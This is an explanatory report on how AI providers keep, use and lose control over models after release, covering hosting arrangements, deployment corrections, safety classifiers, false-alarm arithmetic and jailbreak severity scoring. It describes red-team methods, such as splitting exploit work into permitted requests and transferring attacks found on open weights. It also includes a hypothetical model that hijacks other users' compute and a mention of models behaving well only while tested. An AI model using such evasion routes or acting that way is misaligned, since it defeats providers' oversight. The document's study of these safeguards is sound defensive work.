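# Revoking and changing AI models after release: how far providers' control reaches and who holds it

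## What a provider still controls after a model is released

A company that releases an AI model can keep it on computers it controls and let people use it over a network, or it can give out the model as a file. This choice determines what the company can do later if it finds a flaw, catches a customer misusing the model or receives a government order. If it kept the model, it can cut off users, change how the model behaves or withdraw it, but it can do very little once it has given out the file.

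On 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic received a US government order and began shutting off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Meta could not have done the same with LLaMA 1, a language model it released in early 2023, because once copies of a model exist, people can pass them on without the developer's consent. Meta restricted who could have the file, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the release as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

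### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

The model file contains the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Inference means running the model, which a computer does by loading the weights and using them to calculate an answer to a request. Fine-tuning means further training by a user, which adjusts the weights to improve the model at a task. It can also remove safeguards, because the model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned.

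*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes model weights as both information and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy and share it, and on suitable hardware the same file can complete an essay or classify social media posts by their politics. A developer can therefore let people use the model in limited ways without giving them the file.

Almost all of a provider's control over a model after release depends on requests having to pass through the provider's servers. There, the provider can read a request, refuse it, alter the answer or stop answering. The provider loses all of these powers at once when the weights are on someone else's machine, because requests to that copy never reach the provider's servers.

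### Three arrangements

A *hosted model* runs on servers its provider controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests). Because users log in, the provider can block an account. It can also limit how many requests an account sends and revise its rules as it learns. Shevlane reports that when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 models to outside developers in this way, it sorted uses into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and could watch for breaches. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Fine-tuning can still weaken safeguards, but the provider holds the altered copy and can withdraw it.

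A provider's control over a hosted model is still incomplete. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a provider cannot be certain whether an approved user is sharing a password or a screen with an unapproved person.

In a *customer-run deployment*, a model's unpublished weights run inside a customer's or contractor's own systems. Customers want this when their data cannot leave those systems or when a connection is unreliable. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages. Newsday reported that Anthropic has told a US appeals court that it cannot manipulate its Claude models once they are deployed in the Pentagon's classified networks. The provider knows who has the weights and can hold that party to a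 contract, but its technical control depends on what the customer allows into its systems. Shevlane mentions an expiring software key as a partial remedy, but judges such methods less secure than keeping the model on the provider's side.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between running such a model on the user's own hardware, on general rented computers, and with a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer doesn't see users' requests by default in any of these cases. A specialised host knows which models it is running, so a developer could ask it to monitor or moderate use. The developer can also ask the sites that distribute the weights to stop. Neither step affects the copies that people already hold.

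| Can the provider... | Hosted model | Customer-run deployment | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| see use? | Yes | Only what the customer shares | No, unless a hosting company helps |
| block a user? | Yes, by account | Only through the customer | No |
| change behaviour? | Yes | Only if the customer installs the change | Not in existing copies |
| replace the version? | Yes | Only if the customer installs the new one | It can publish a new one, but the old one still runs |
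| shut the model down? | Yes | Only with the customer's cooperation, or when a software key expires | No; it can only try to stop further downloads |

The columns describe copies of a model, and one model can have copies in several columns. For example, OpenAI offered o3 as a hosted model while Los Alamos ran it on Venado. Withdrawing a model's hosted copy would not by itself stop a copy inside a customer's network, so a claim that a provider "can shut the model down" should specify which copies.

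The right-hand column also overstates how free a downloader is in practice. Large models need hardware that few people own, as Solaiman observes, so many people who may download the weights cannot run them. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes more generally between whether a developer has made a component available and whether people have the resources and skill to use it. Hosting companies therefore have some control over open-weight models, since they can refuse to run one. The developer can use this control only if the hosts agree to help, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model without them.

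### Models rented through a cloud company

Many businesses use a hosted model through a reseller. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents out models from Anthropic and other developers through a service named Bedrock. To the customer these models are hosted, because the customer never receives the weights. But the developer has less access than it would if it hosted the model itself. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS staff run and the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, requests or answers.

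A shutdown then requires two companies to act. On the evening of the June order, about four hours after Anthropic received it, AWS posted a notice to customers. The notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), said that "Anthropic has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users, to support compliance with the government's directive. AWS complied, and nothing suggests that it hesitated. But Anthropic had to ask, and a reseller that was slow or disagreed would have been an obstacle.

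Anthropic gained and then lost the ability to see what customers do with its model on Bedrock. Until the summer of 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), requests and answers on Bedrock stayed inside AWS for every model. When Fable 5 launched, customers had to agree that AWS would send their requests and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review them. AWS has since changed the rule. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the material for up to 30 days and its own staff may review it, while Anthropic receives none of it. Anthropic still requires customers to accept the review, and those who decline cannot use the model unless they qualify for an exemption.

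So a developer can set terms for use that it cannot observe. It relies on the reseller to notice abuse, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of AWS's own rules or those of the model's developer. Some safeguards carry over to the reseller's platform and depend less on anyone watching for abuse. Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect requests or answers and block some of them, and AWS tells Bedrock customers to expect refusals from these in cybersecurity and biology. A reseller arrangement falls between the first two columns of the table, because the developer keeps most of the five powers but exercises several through another company's staff and machines.

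### Where the ideas come from

Before 2022, people who worried about the misuse of AI research mostly asked what to publish. A laboratory might release a description of a model but not its weights, or a small version but not the large one. Shevlane argued that this approach could not work well for a technology with both good and bad uses, because any amount of information that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could not get text from the model unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of it.

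He added that whoever gives out information cannot later take it back, and that whoever receives it can pass it on. The first problem matters because developers are poor at predicting what a technology will do, and because the dangers can change after release as other tools appear or more people try to misuse it.

Shevlane's alternative, *structured access*, gives users a controlled way to interact with the model instead of the model file. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. Without this second set, the use controls achieve little, because a person who can retrain the model at home can ignore them. Shevlane thought cloud services suited the scheme best, partly because a developer could revoke a capability that turned out to be unsafe.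 He argued from how software works, with GPT-3 as an early example, and offered no measurements of how often revoking a capability prevents harm.

A year later Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected to treating release as a choice between open and closed. She described a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. At the fully open level, the developer also releases the other components, such as the training data. Hosted and API access correspond to the hosted model in the table, and the last two levels to the open-weight model. No level corresponds to customer-run deployment. The closest match is a download limited to approved users. Solaiman thought such limits were unreliable because researchers share with one another, but still a barrier.

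A model's position on the gradient can also change. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, studying the risks as it went. Stability AI planned something similar in 2022 for its image generator Stable Diffusion, with hosted access first and the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A model can thus become more open without its developer's consent, and the developer can't reverse this once the weights have been widely copied.

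By 2023 several leading developers had chosen to host their models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of structured access. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out how a developer should respond when a released model proves dangerous, with measures ranging from limits on single users to full shutdown. They confined the plan to models whose access the developer or another upstream company still controls, and called such restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. They also advised developers to be careful with partners who hold the weights, which is the customer-run case.

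Kapoor and colleagues named five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, greater scope for customising, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and its inability to monitor or moderate use. They argued that together these properties produce both the benefits and the risks of open models. The group included people from Meta, Mozilla, GitHub and Hugging Face, which have a stake in open software, yet they wrote that "open release of model weights is irreversible". Supporters and critics of open release therefore largely agree about what control a developer loses by releasing weights.

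### Where people part

They disagree about the value of recall, the power to take a model out of use after release. That value depends largely on whether a correction arrives in time. A correction here means any withdrawal of access or change of behaviour made in response to a problem found after release. Somebody has to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it, but O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn that automated systems can fail rapidly.

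People also disagree about which copies of a model a provider's correction doesn't reach. It doesn't reach weights that have been downloaded, leaked or stolen. Shevlane raised a less obvious case, in which a user trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model has some of the original's abilities without any of its provider's controls.

A provider could keep some control over a released model if that control were built into the weights. Researchers have proposed encrypting weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, or building models that stop working properly when someone tampers with them. Shevlane described the general effort to control software on a user's own computer as "an uphill struggle". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists models that resist modification, along with deployment corrections,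 as unsolved problems.

If a model can be revoked, someone has to decide when to revoke it. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Kapoor and colleagues saw it as a benefit of open models that no single developer decides what behaviour is acceptable. In June 2026, the government made the decision, and Anthropic carried out the order while saying publicly that it disagreed.

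## How access is withdrawn and behaviour is changed

A provider that finds a fault in a hosted model has many options short of switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues sort twenty measures into five types. Limits on users bar particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list. Limits on frequency cap how many prompts a person may send, or how many people and applications may use the model. Limits on capabilities or features reduce what the model can do, for instance by shortening the text it can process at once, filtering its answers or no longer letting customers fine-tune it. Limits on uses forbid high-stakes applications, confine the model to a narrow job or cut it off from the web and other software. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

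A provider can combine these measures. For example, it could let outside auditors fine-tune a model while giving everyone else a version without that option. Software can also apply some of the measures automatically. An output filter has to be automatic, because knowledge such as the design of a new pathogen can't be withdrawn once a user has read it.

### Preparing, monitoring, executing, recovering

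O'Brien and colleagues also propose a four-stage procedure for deciding which measure to use and when. They modelled it on a US government guide to handling computer security incidents.

To prepare, the company works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting and writes down who may give the order. One threshold is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. It would already have agreed on a fallback with the safety-critical customers in case they lose the model too, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. A company whose contracts promise a minimum amount of uptime, with no exception for emergencies, will feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

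Monitoring draws on repeated tests of the released model, automated checks of requests and answers, users' complaints and the news. Staff sort the resulting alarms into real incidents, permitted activity such as a security test, and false alarms. If false alarms are too common, staff stop treating alarms as emergencies.

Execution begins with containment, which might only mean disabling one account. The company then has to fix the underlying fault and check that the fix works and has not caused a new problem. In recovery, it decides whether the model is fit to return, compensates any customers it owes, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the fault.

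The plan illustrates all four stages with an invented case. One copy of a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power, and customers start getting irrelevant answers in the middle of the night. Once users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five in the morning the security team has concluded that this is a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the company's written plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without further approval. The company later traces the hack to the model itself and keeps it offline. The cutoff and the shutdown were possible that night only because the company had set the threshold and given the leader this authority in advance.

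### From one account to the whole model

The table lists the technical means from narrowest to broadest. The speeds are rough and cover only the technical step, not the time a company needs to notice a problem and decide what to do.

| Means | What the provider alters | Speed | Aim | Can the provider undo it? | Can users see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account or key | Who may send requests | Almost immediate | One customer, who may serve many people | Yes | Yes, those cut off |
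| Rate limit | How many requests a user may send in a given time | Almost immediate | Heavy users, whatever their purpose | Yes | Only those who reach the limit |
| Removing a tool | Which other software the model can operate | Almost immediate | Every use of that tool | Yes | Usually, as a feature disappears |
| Safety classifier | Which requests and answers get through | Quick to adjust, days or weeks to retrain | A subject, with errors in both directions | Yes | Only if the provider tells them |
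| Changed system prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Quick, apart from testing | Every conversation that includes the prompt | Yes | Only if the provider publishes it |
| Retraining | The weights | Weeks or more | A type of behaviour, with side effects | Yes, if it kept the old weights | Only through changed answers, unless announced |
| Rollback | Which version runs | Quick, if the old version is ready to run | Everything new in the current version | Yes | Usually |
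| Shutdown | Whether the model runs at all | Hours | All users and uses | Yes, unless it destroys the weights | Yes |

Closing an account is an imprecise way to stop misuse. A business's software gets access to a model by sending a key, which is a secret code, with each request, and thousands of people may be using that software. If one of them misuses the model, the provider may not be able to tell which one, and disabling the key cuts off all of them.

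Rate limits help against harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation, but do little about a single dangerous answer. They can also limit what people can build on a model. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts after a long period of safe use. Programs that let the model act on its own, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, become practical. Some people use them for hacking and political destabilisation, so the company restores the cap for all but pre-approved, safety-critical customers.

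A tool is software that a model can operate, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Without a tool that runs code, the model can still write harmful code but can't run it. But the provider controls only the tools it supplies, and a customer who uses the model through an API can connect it to other software.

A system prompt is text that the provider places before a user's conversation to tell the model how to behave. It needs no training, but the model may follow it imperfectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September successors to the models in the June order, reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the models handled harmful requests on the company's website, claude.ai. Business customers generally write their own system prompts, so changes to the claude.ai prompt don't reach them.

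Retraining can have unintended effects on behaviour, so a new version can improve in one respect and get worse in another. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5, but in separate tests it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

Rollback avoids the wait for retraining but loses the newer version's improvements. It also fails if the older version has the same fault. In the hijacked-requests case, the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether that model could behave the same way.

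Shutdown has been quick when few people depended on the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, which produced false information, after three days. They worry that companies will hesitate once other businesses have built a model into their products, because a sudden shutdown could then break applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Most forms of shutdown are reversible. A provider can restore a model after taking it off the market or cutting power to its servers, but not after deleting every copy of the weights.

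### How Fable 5's classifiers treat a request

Safety classifiers let a provider block one subject while leaving the rest of the model in use. Anthropic used them to sell one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone trains another model on Fable's answers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

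Inspection for cybersecurity has two steps, as SC Media reported at the launch of Fable 5 and Anthropic describes again for Fable 5.1. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while working on a request. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines the exchange. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the separate language model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because those make large-scale abuse possible.

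The response to a blocked request depends on how the user reached the model. In most of Anthropic's own products, a fallback model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that API customers got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback. The provider chooses whether to show a notice, since it could technically pass a request to a weaker model without telling anyone.

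A blocked user gets only what the fallback model can provide. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently in its tests of cyber ability, so it concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. That conclusion applies only to users who don't get past the classifiers. Anthropic said at launch that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on roughly 8% of its test tasks, but its mix of tasks differs from everyday use.

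Requests don't divide neatly into harmful and harmless, so Anthropic has to choose where to draw the line. Anthropic uses four categories for cybersecurity:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Security professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 blocks it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
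- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, mostly help defenders.
- Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

A classifier that blocked only requests it recognised as high-risk would let some disguised ones through. Anthropic therefore sets its classifier to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra coverage the *safety margin*. The margin consists largely of low-risk dual uses, and the classifier blocks a large fraction of them. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

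Changes in the company's policy also change what users can do with a model. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code, the readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not.

Classifiers cannot catch some attacks because each request is permitted on its own. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Blocking these requests would also block the legitimate work they resemble. Anthropic says that keeping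 users' traffic for 30 days will help it find attacks spread across many requests.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful.

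The harmful share of blocked requests is *cH* / (*cH* + *f*(*N* − *H*)), where *N* is the number of requests, *H* the number that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The next table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time. Its figures are daily averages, so 0.1 missed requests means one every ten days.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocks |
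|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 99.9 | 0.1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1 | about 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 99% | 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

A classifier's catch rate determines how much harm gets through, and its false-alarm rate determines how many ordinary users it disturbs. Each rate has almost no effect on the other outcome, but a provider usually can't set them separately, because widening the safety margin raises both. To catch more harmful requests without more false alarms, the provider needs a better classifier.

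The result is lopsided because harmful requests are so rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the original classifier would block 9,900 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones.

A 99% catch rate also offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Similarly, with a 1% false-alarm rate, an ordinary user who sent 20 harmless requests would have an 18% chance of having at least one blocked. Real requests aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show why a provider might combine classifiers with rate limits and account closures, which restrict how often an attacker can try.

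Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a classifier added before the model's return blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmful requests in general.

### Retuning the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It had judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

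Anthropic released an improved version of the classifier on 7 August 2026, after several weeks of work. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier allows, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

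The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic offers a separate program for that work, which gives verified life scientists looser safeguards. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, Anthropic is replacing a limit on capabilities with a limit on users.

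The 85% figure measures convenience better than safety, because it counts all fallbacks, mistaken and correct alike. In the invented example, an 85% cut would reduce daily blocks from 10,098 to about 1,515. Those 1,515 could include all 99 harmful requests that the classifier used to catch, or none of them. Anthropic's check on harmful content rules out the second possibility, but the company reported the result only in words, with no catch rate from before or after the change.

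### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It aims to make serious jailbreaks slow and expensive to produce. Anthropic says that before Fable 5 launched, participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

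A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, which may be harmless. Anthropic classes a jailbreak as minor if it gets no further than the safety margin, and a provider can leave a minor one for the next routine update. If a narrow jailbreak exposes something harmful, the provider can train the classifier to recognise that technique while the rest of the model stays in use. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so the provider has no single behaviour to block and may have to restrict the model to approved users or withdraw it until a repair is ready.

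People can disagree about which kind they are facing. Two weeks after the June order, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the severity of the jailbreak behind it was still contested. Anthropic considered it minor. In early July the company published a draft scale that it hopes developers and governments will share, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

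- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor may raise the result but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a flaw that will take a long time to repair and a single output that is dangerous on its own, such as a serious, hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.

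*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, the top of the scale, and a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from tutorials, as an example of CJS-0, the bottom.

Because the scale measures capability gain against existing tools, the same jailbreak can score differently at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been rated severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it also means a jailbreak is rated less severe when competitors release stronger models,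 even if nobody has fixed it. The assessor also has to judge what those other models can do, and outsiders can dispute that judgement.

Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its response, but it has given specifics only for the most severe class, which would include a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. In such cases, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, though the promise includes no deadline for finishing. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic has not said which score would lead it to withdraw a model.

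Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described it on its page as an early draft, and no other developer appears to have adopted it. Anthropic does use the four criteria itself. In the September system card, it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.

A severity scale is useful only if people who find jailbreaks report them. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The channel pays nothing, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* considers it unusually transparent because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. The article also says that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs.

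### Suppressing a behaviour without removing the ability

Classifiers and system prompts leave a model's weights unchanged. Retraining changes the weights, but the usual methods don't permanently remove a dangerous ability.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If they prefer answers that refuse dangerous requests, the model learns to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues note that this steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the capability to produce them. A model can learn to refuse questions about making a poison without losing its knowledge of the chemistry. Jailbreaks are evidence that the capability often remains, because a model that refuses a plain request can sometimes give a correct, detailed answer when the request is worded oddly.

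*Unlearning* is training that tries to remove the ability itself. O'Brien and colleagues list attempts to erase particular concepts from a model as a possible correction. Success is hard to confirm, because a model that fails to answer in a test may have lost the ability, or the tester may not have found the prompt that draws it out. O'Brien and colleagues are willing to count a method as removal to the extent that it prevents users from accessing the ability. That standard suits a hosted model, whose provider can add a classifier if an ability resurfaces.

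Removing an ability from a model would also take it away from people who use it for good purposes. Defenders look for software flaws with the same skills as attackers, and scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic leaves these abilities in the weights that Fable and Mythos share, and uses safeguards outside the weights to limit who can use them. This depends on keeping the weights secure, because anyone who ran Fable 5's weights without the classifiers would in effect have Mythos 5.

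## The case for keeping models where they can be recalled

Some researchers think developers should keep any sufficiently capable model hosted, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, because nobody can be sure at release what it will do. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control of access to such models, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* concludes that developers should not open-source some of them, "at least not initially".

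Neither work opposes open release in general. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that open release has brought substantial net benefits so far. The concern is models that could cause extreme harm, for instance by helping a non-expert obtain a biological weapon. Some of these models may become safe to release openly as society's defences improve, and a developer that has hosted such a model can publish the weights then.

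Both sides accept that a provider can correct only the copies it controls. The argument for hosting adds three claims:

1. Some of a model's dangers appear only after release.
2. The provider can notice them.
3. A correction made at that point still prevents much of the harm.

If all three are true of a model that could do enough damage, the developer should keep it hosted, at least until the developer understands the danger better.

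### Why dangers appear late

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release misses some risks. The methods are young, and testers can't try every use of a general-purpose model. Some dangers arise only when the model interacts with other software or with people determined to misuse it. A model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Other harms take time to develop, such as an essential industry becoming vulnerable because it has shed its workers.

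Even a perfect test would cover only what people could do with the model on the day of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered one prompt at a time until someone wrote AutoGPT, a free program that supplies the follow-up prompts so that the model can work towards a larger goal. ChemCrow connects a language model to 17 chemistry tools, and its developers found that it helps experts and lowers barriers for non-experts. Neither required changing the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people can build such extensions quickly, while a new base model takes months, so a risk assessment can soon be out of date.

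A hosted model can also become more dangerous because of another company's model. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' invented cases, a company has run a model safely for six months when the weights of a competitor's model leak. People use the leaked model to devise attacks on the hosted one faster than its provider can block them, and the hosted model gives out a process for making airborne rabies. The provider considers keeping access open for trusted customers but decides attackers could break into their accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone, uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences, then restores service.

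Attacks developed on open models can also work on hosted ones. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* reports that researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to find strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The same method worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

A later defence of O'Brien and colleagues' plan (Tech Policy Press, 2024) cited jailbreaks and newly found abilities to argue that tests before release may greatly underestimate what a model can do. It conceded that the incidents up to then had been relatively harmless. They were good evidence that people discover abilities late, but weaker evidence that a late discovery will be disastrous. The stakes have since risen, given Anthropic's judgement that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Developers also accept the point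 about testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a "lower-bound, rather than a ceiling".

### Noticing the danger and acting on it

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three sources of information for providers after release: data on how customers use the model, data from the applications they build on it, and incident reports. A provider that hosts its model directly can see the requests, but for the rest it depends on its customers and on public incident databases, which are voluntary and don't work well together.

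Developers of open-weight models have much less evidence of how people misuse their models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that they look for abuse of comparable hosted models, on the assumption that people misuse downloaded models in similar ways, and that they inspect modified versions that people host publicly. These methods can reveal types of misuse, but developers still can't see most use of their models.

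A provider that hosts its model may still miss harm the model causes. O'Brien and colleagues concede that patient attackers can space out their steps so that monitoring doesn't link them, and that gradual social harm may never look like an incident.

The argument that correcting a model still helps after it has given a harmful answer is mainly that the correction can prevent more such answers. The provider can't take back a pathogen design that one user already has, but it can stop the next user from obtaining one. The argument is therefore strongest for harm that accumulates over many uses, and weakest where a single answer could cause a catastrophe.

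A developer that has published weights can release a repaired version, but it can't make anyone switch. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* reports that even developers who build on ordinary open-source software usually fail to install its updates. They have less reason to install a safety update to an AI model, because it often removes abilities, while an ordinary update usually improves the product. Users who want the old abilities, including those who mean harm, will keep the old version. They can also remove some safeguards themselves. For example, deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

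### A worked example

In this invented example, a model has a 5% chance of proving dangerous, and if it does, it causes 10 units of harm a day until someone corrects it. Expected harm is the chance of danger times the daily harm times the number of days until correction.

If the model is hosted and its provider corrects it after 14 days, expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 14 = 7 units. If its weights are public and it stays in use for 1,000 days, expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 1,000 = 500 units. Hosting therefore reduces expected harm by 493 units.

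Suppose equally capable models become freely available after 90 days whatever this developer does. People who want the dangerous ability can then get it elsewhere, so publishing the weights adds only the harm from the first 90 days. That harm is 0.05 × 10 × 90 = 45 units, and the advantage of hosting shrinks to 38. Total harm may still reach 500 units, but 455 of them would have occurred without the release.

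The next table varies the time the provider takes to correct the hosted model.

| Time to correction | Expected harm if hosted | Advantage of hosting, no equivalent models | Advantage of hosting, equivalents free after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 | 493 | 38 |
| 60 days | 30 | 470 | 15 |
| 90 days | 45 | 455 | 0 |

If no equivalent models exist, a slow correction is nearly as good as a fast one, because either prevents most of the 1,000 days of harm. But if equivalents arrive after 90 days, a provider that takes 60 days instead of 14 to correct its model loses more than half of the advantage.

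The example leaves out the benefits of open release. If those exceed 38 units, the developer in the 90-day case should publish the weights despite the risk. So the case for hosting depends heavily on whether and how soon equally capable open models appear. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that corrections would do less good in the long run if open models caught up quickly.

### What companies have promised

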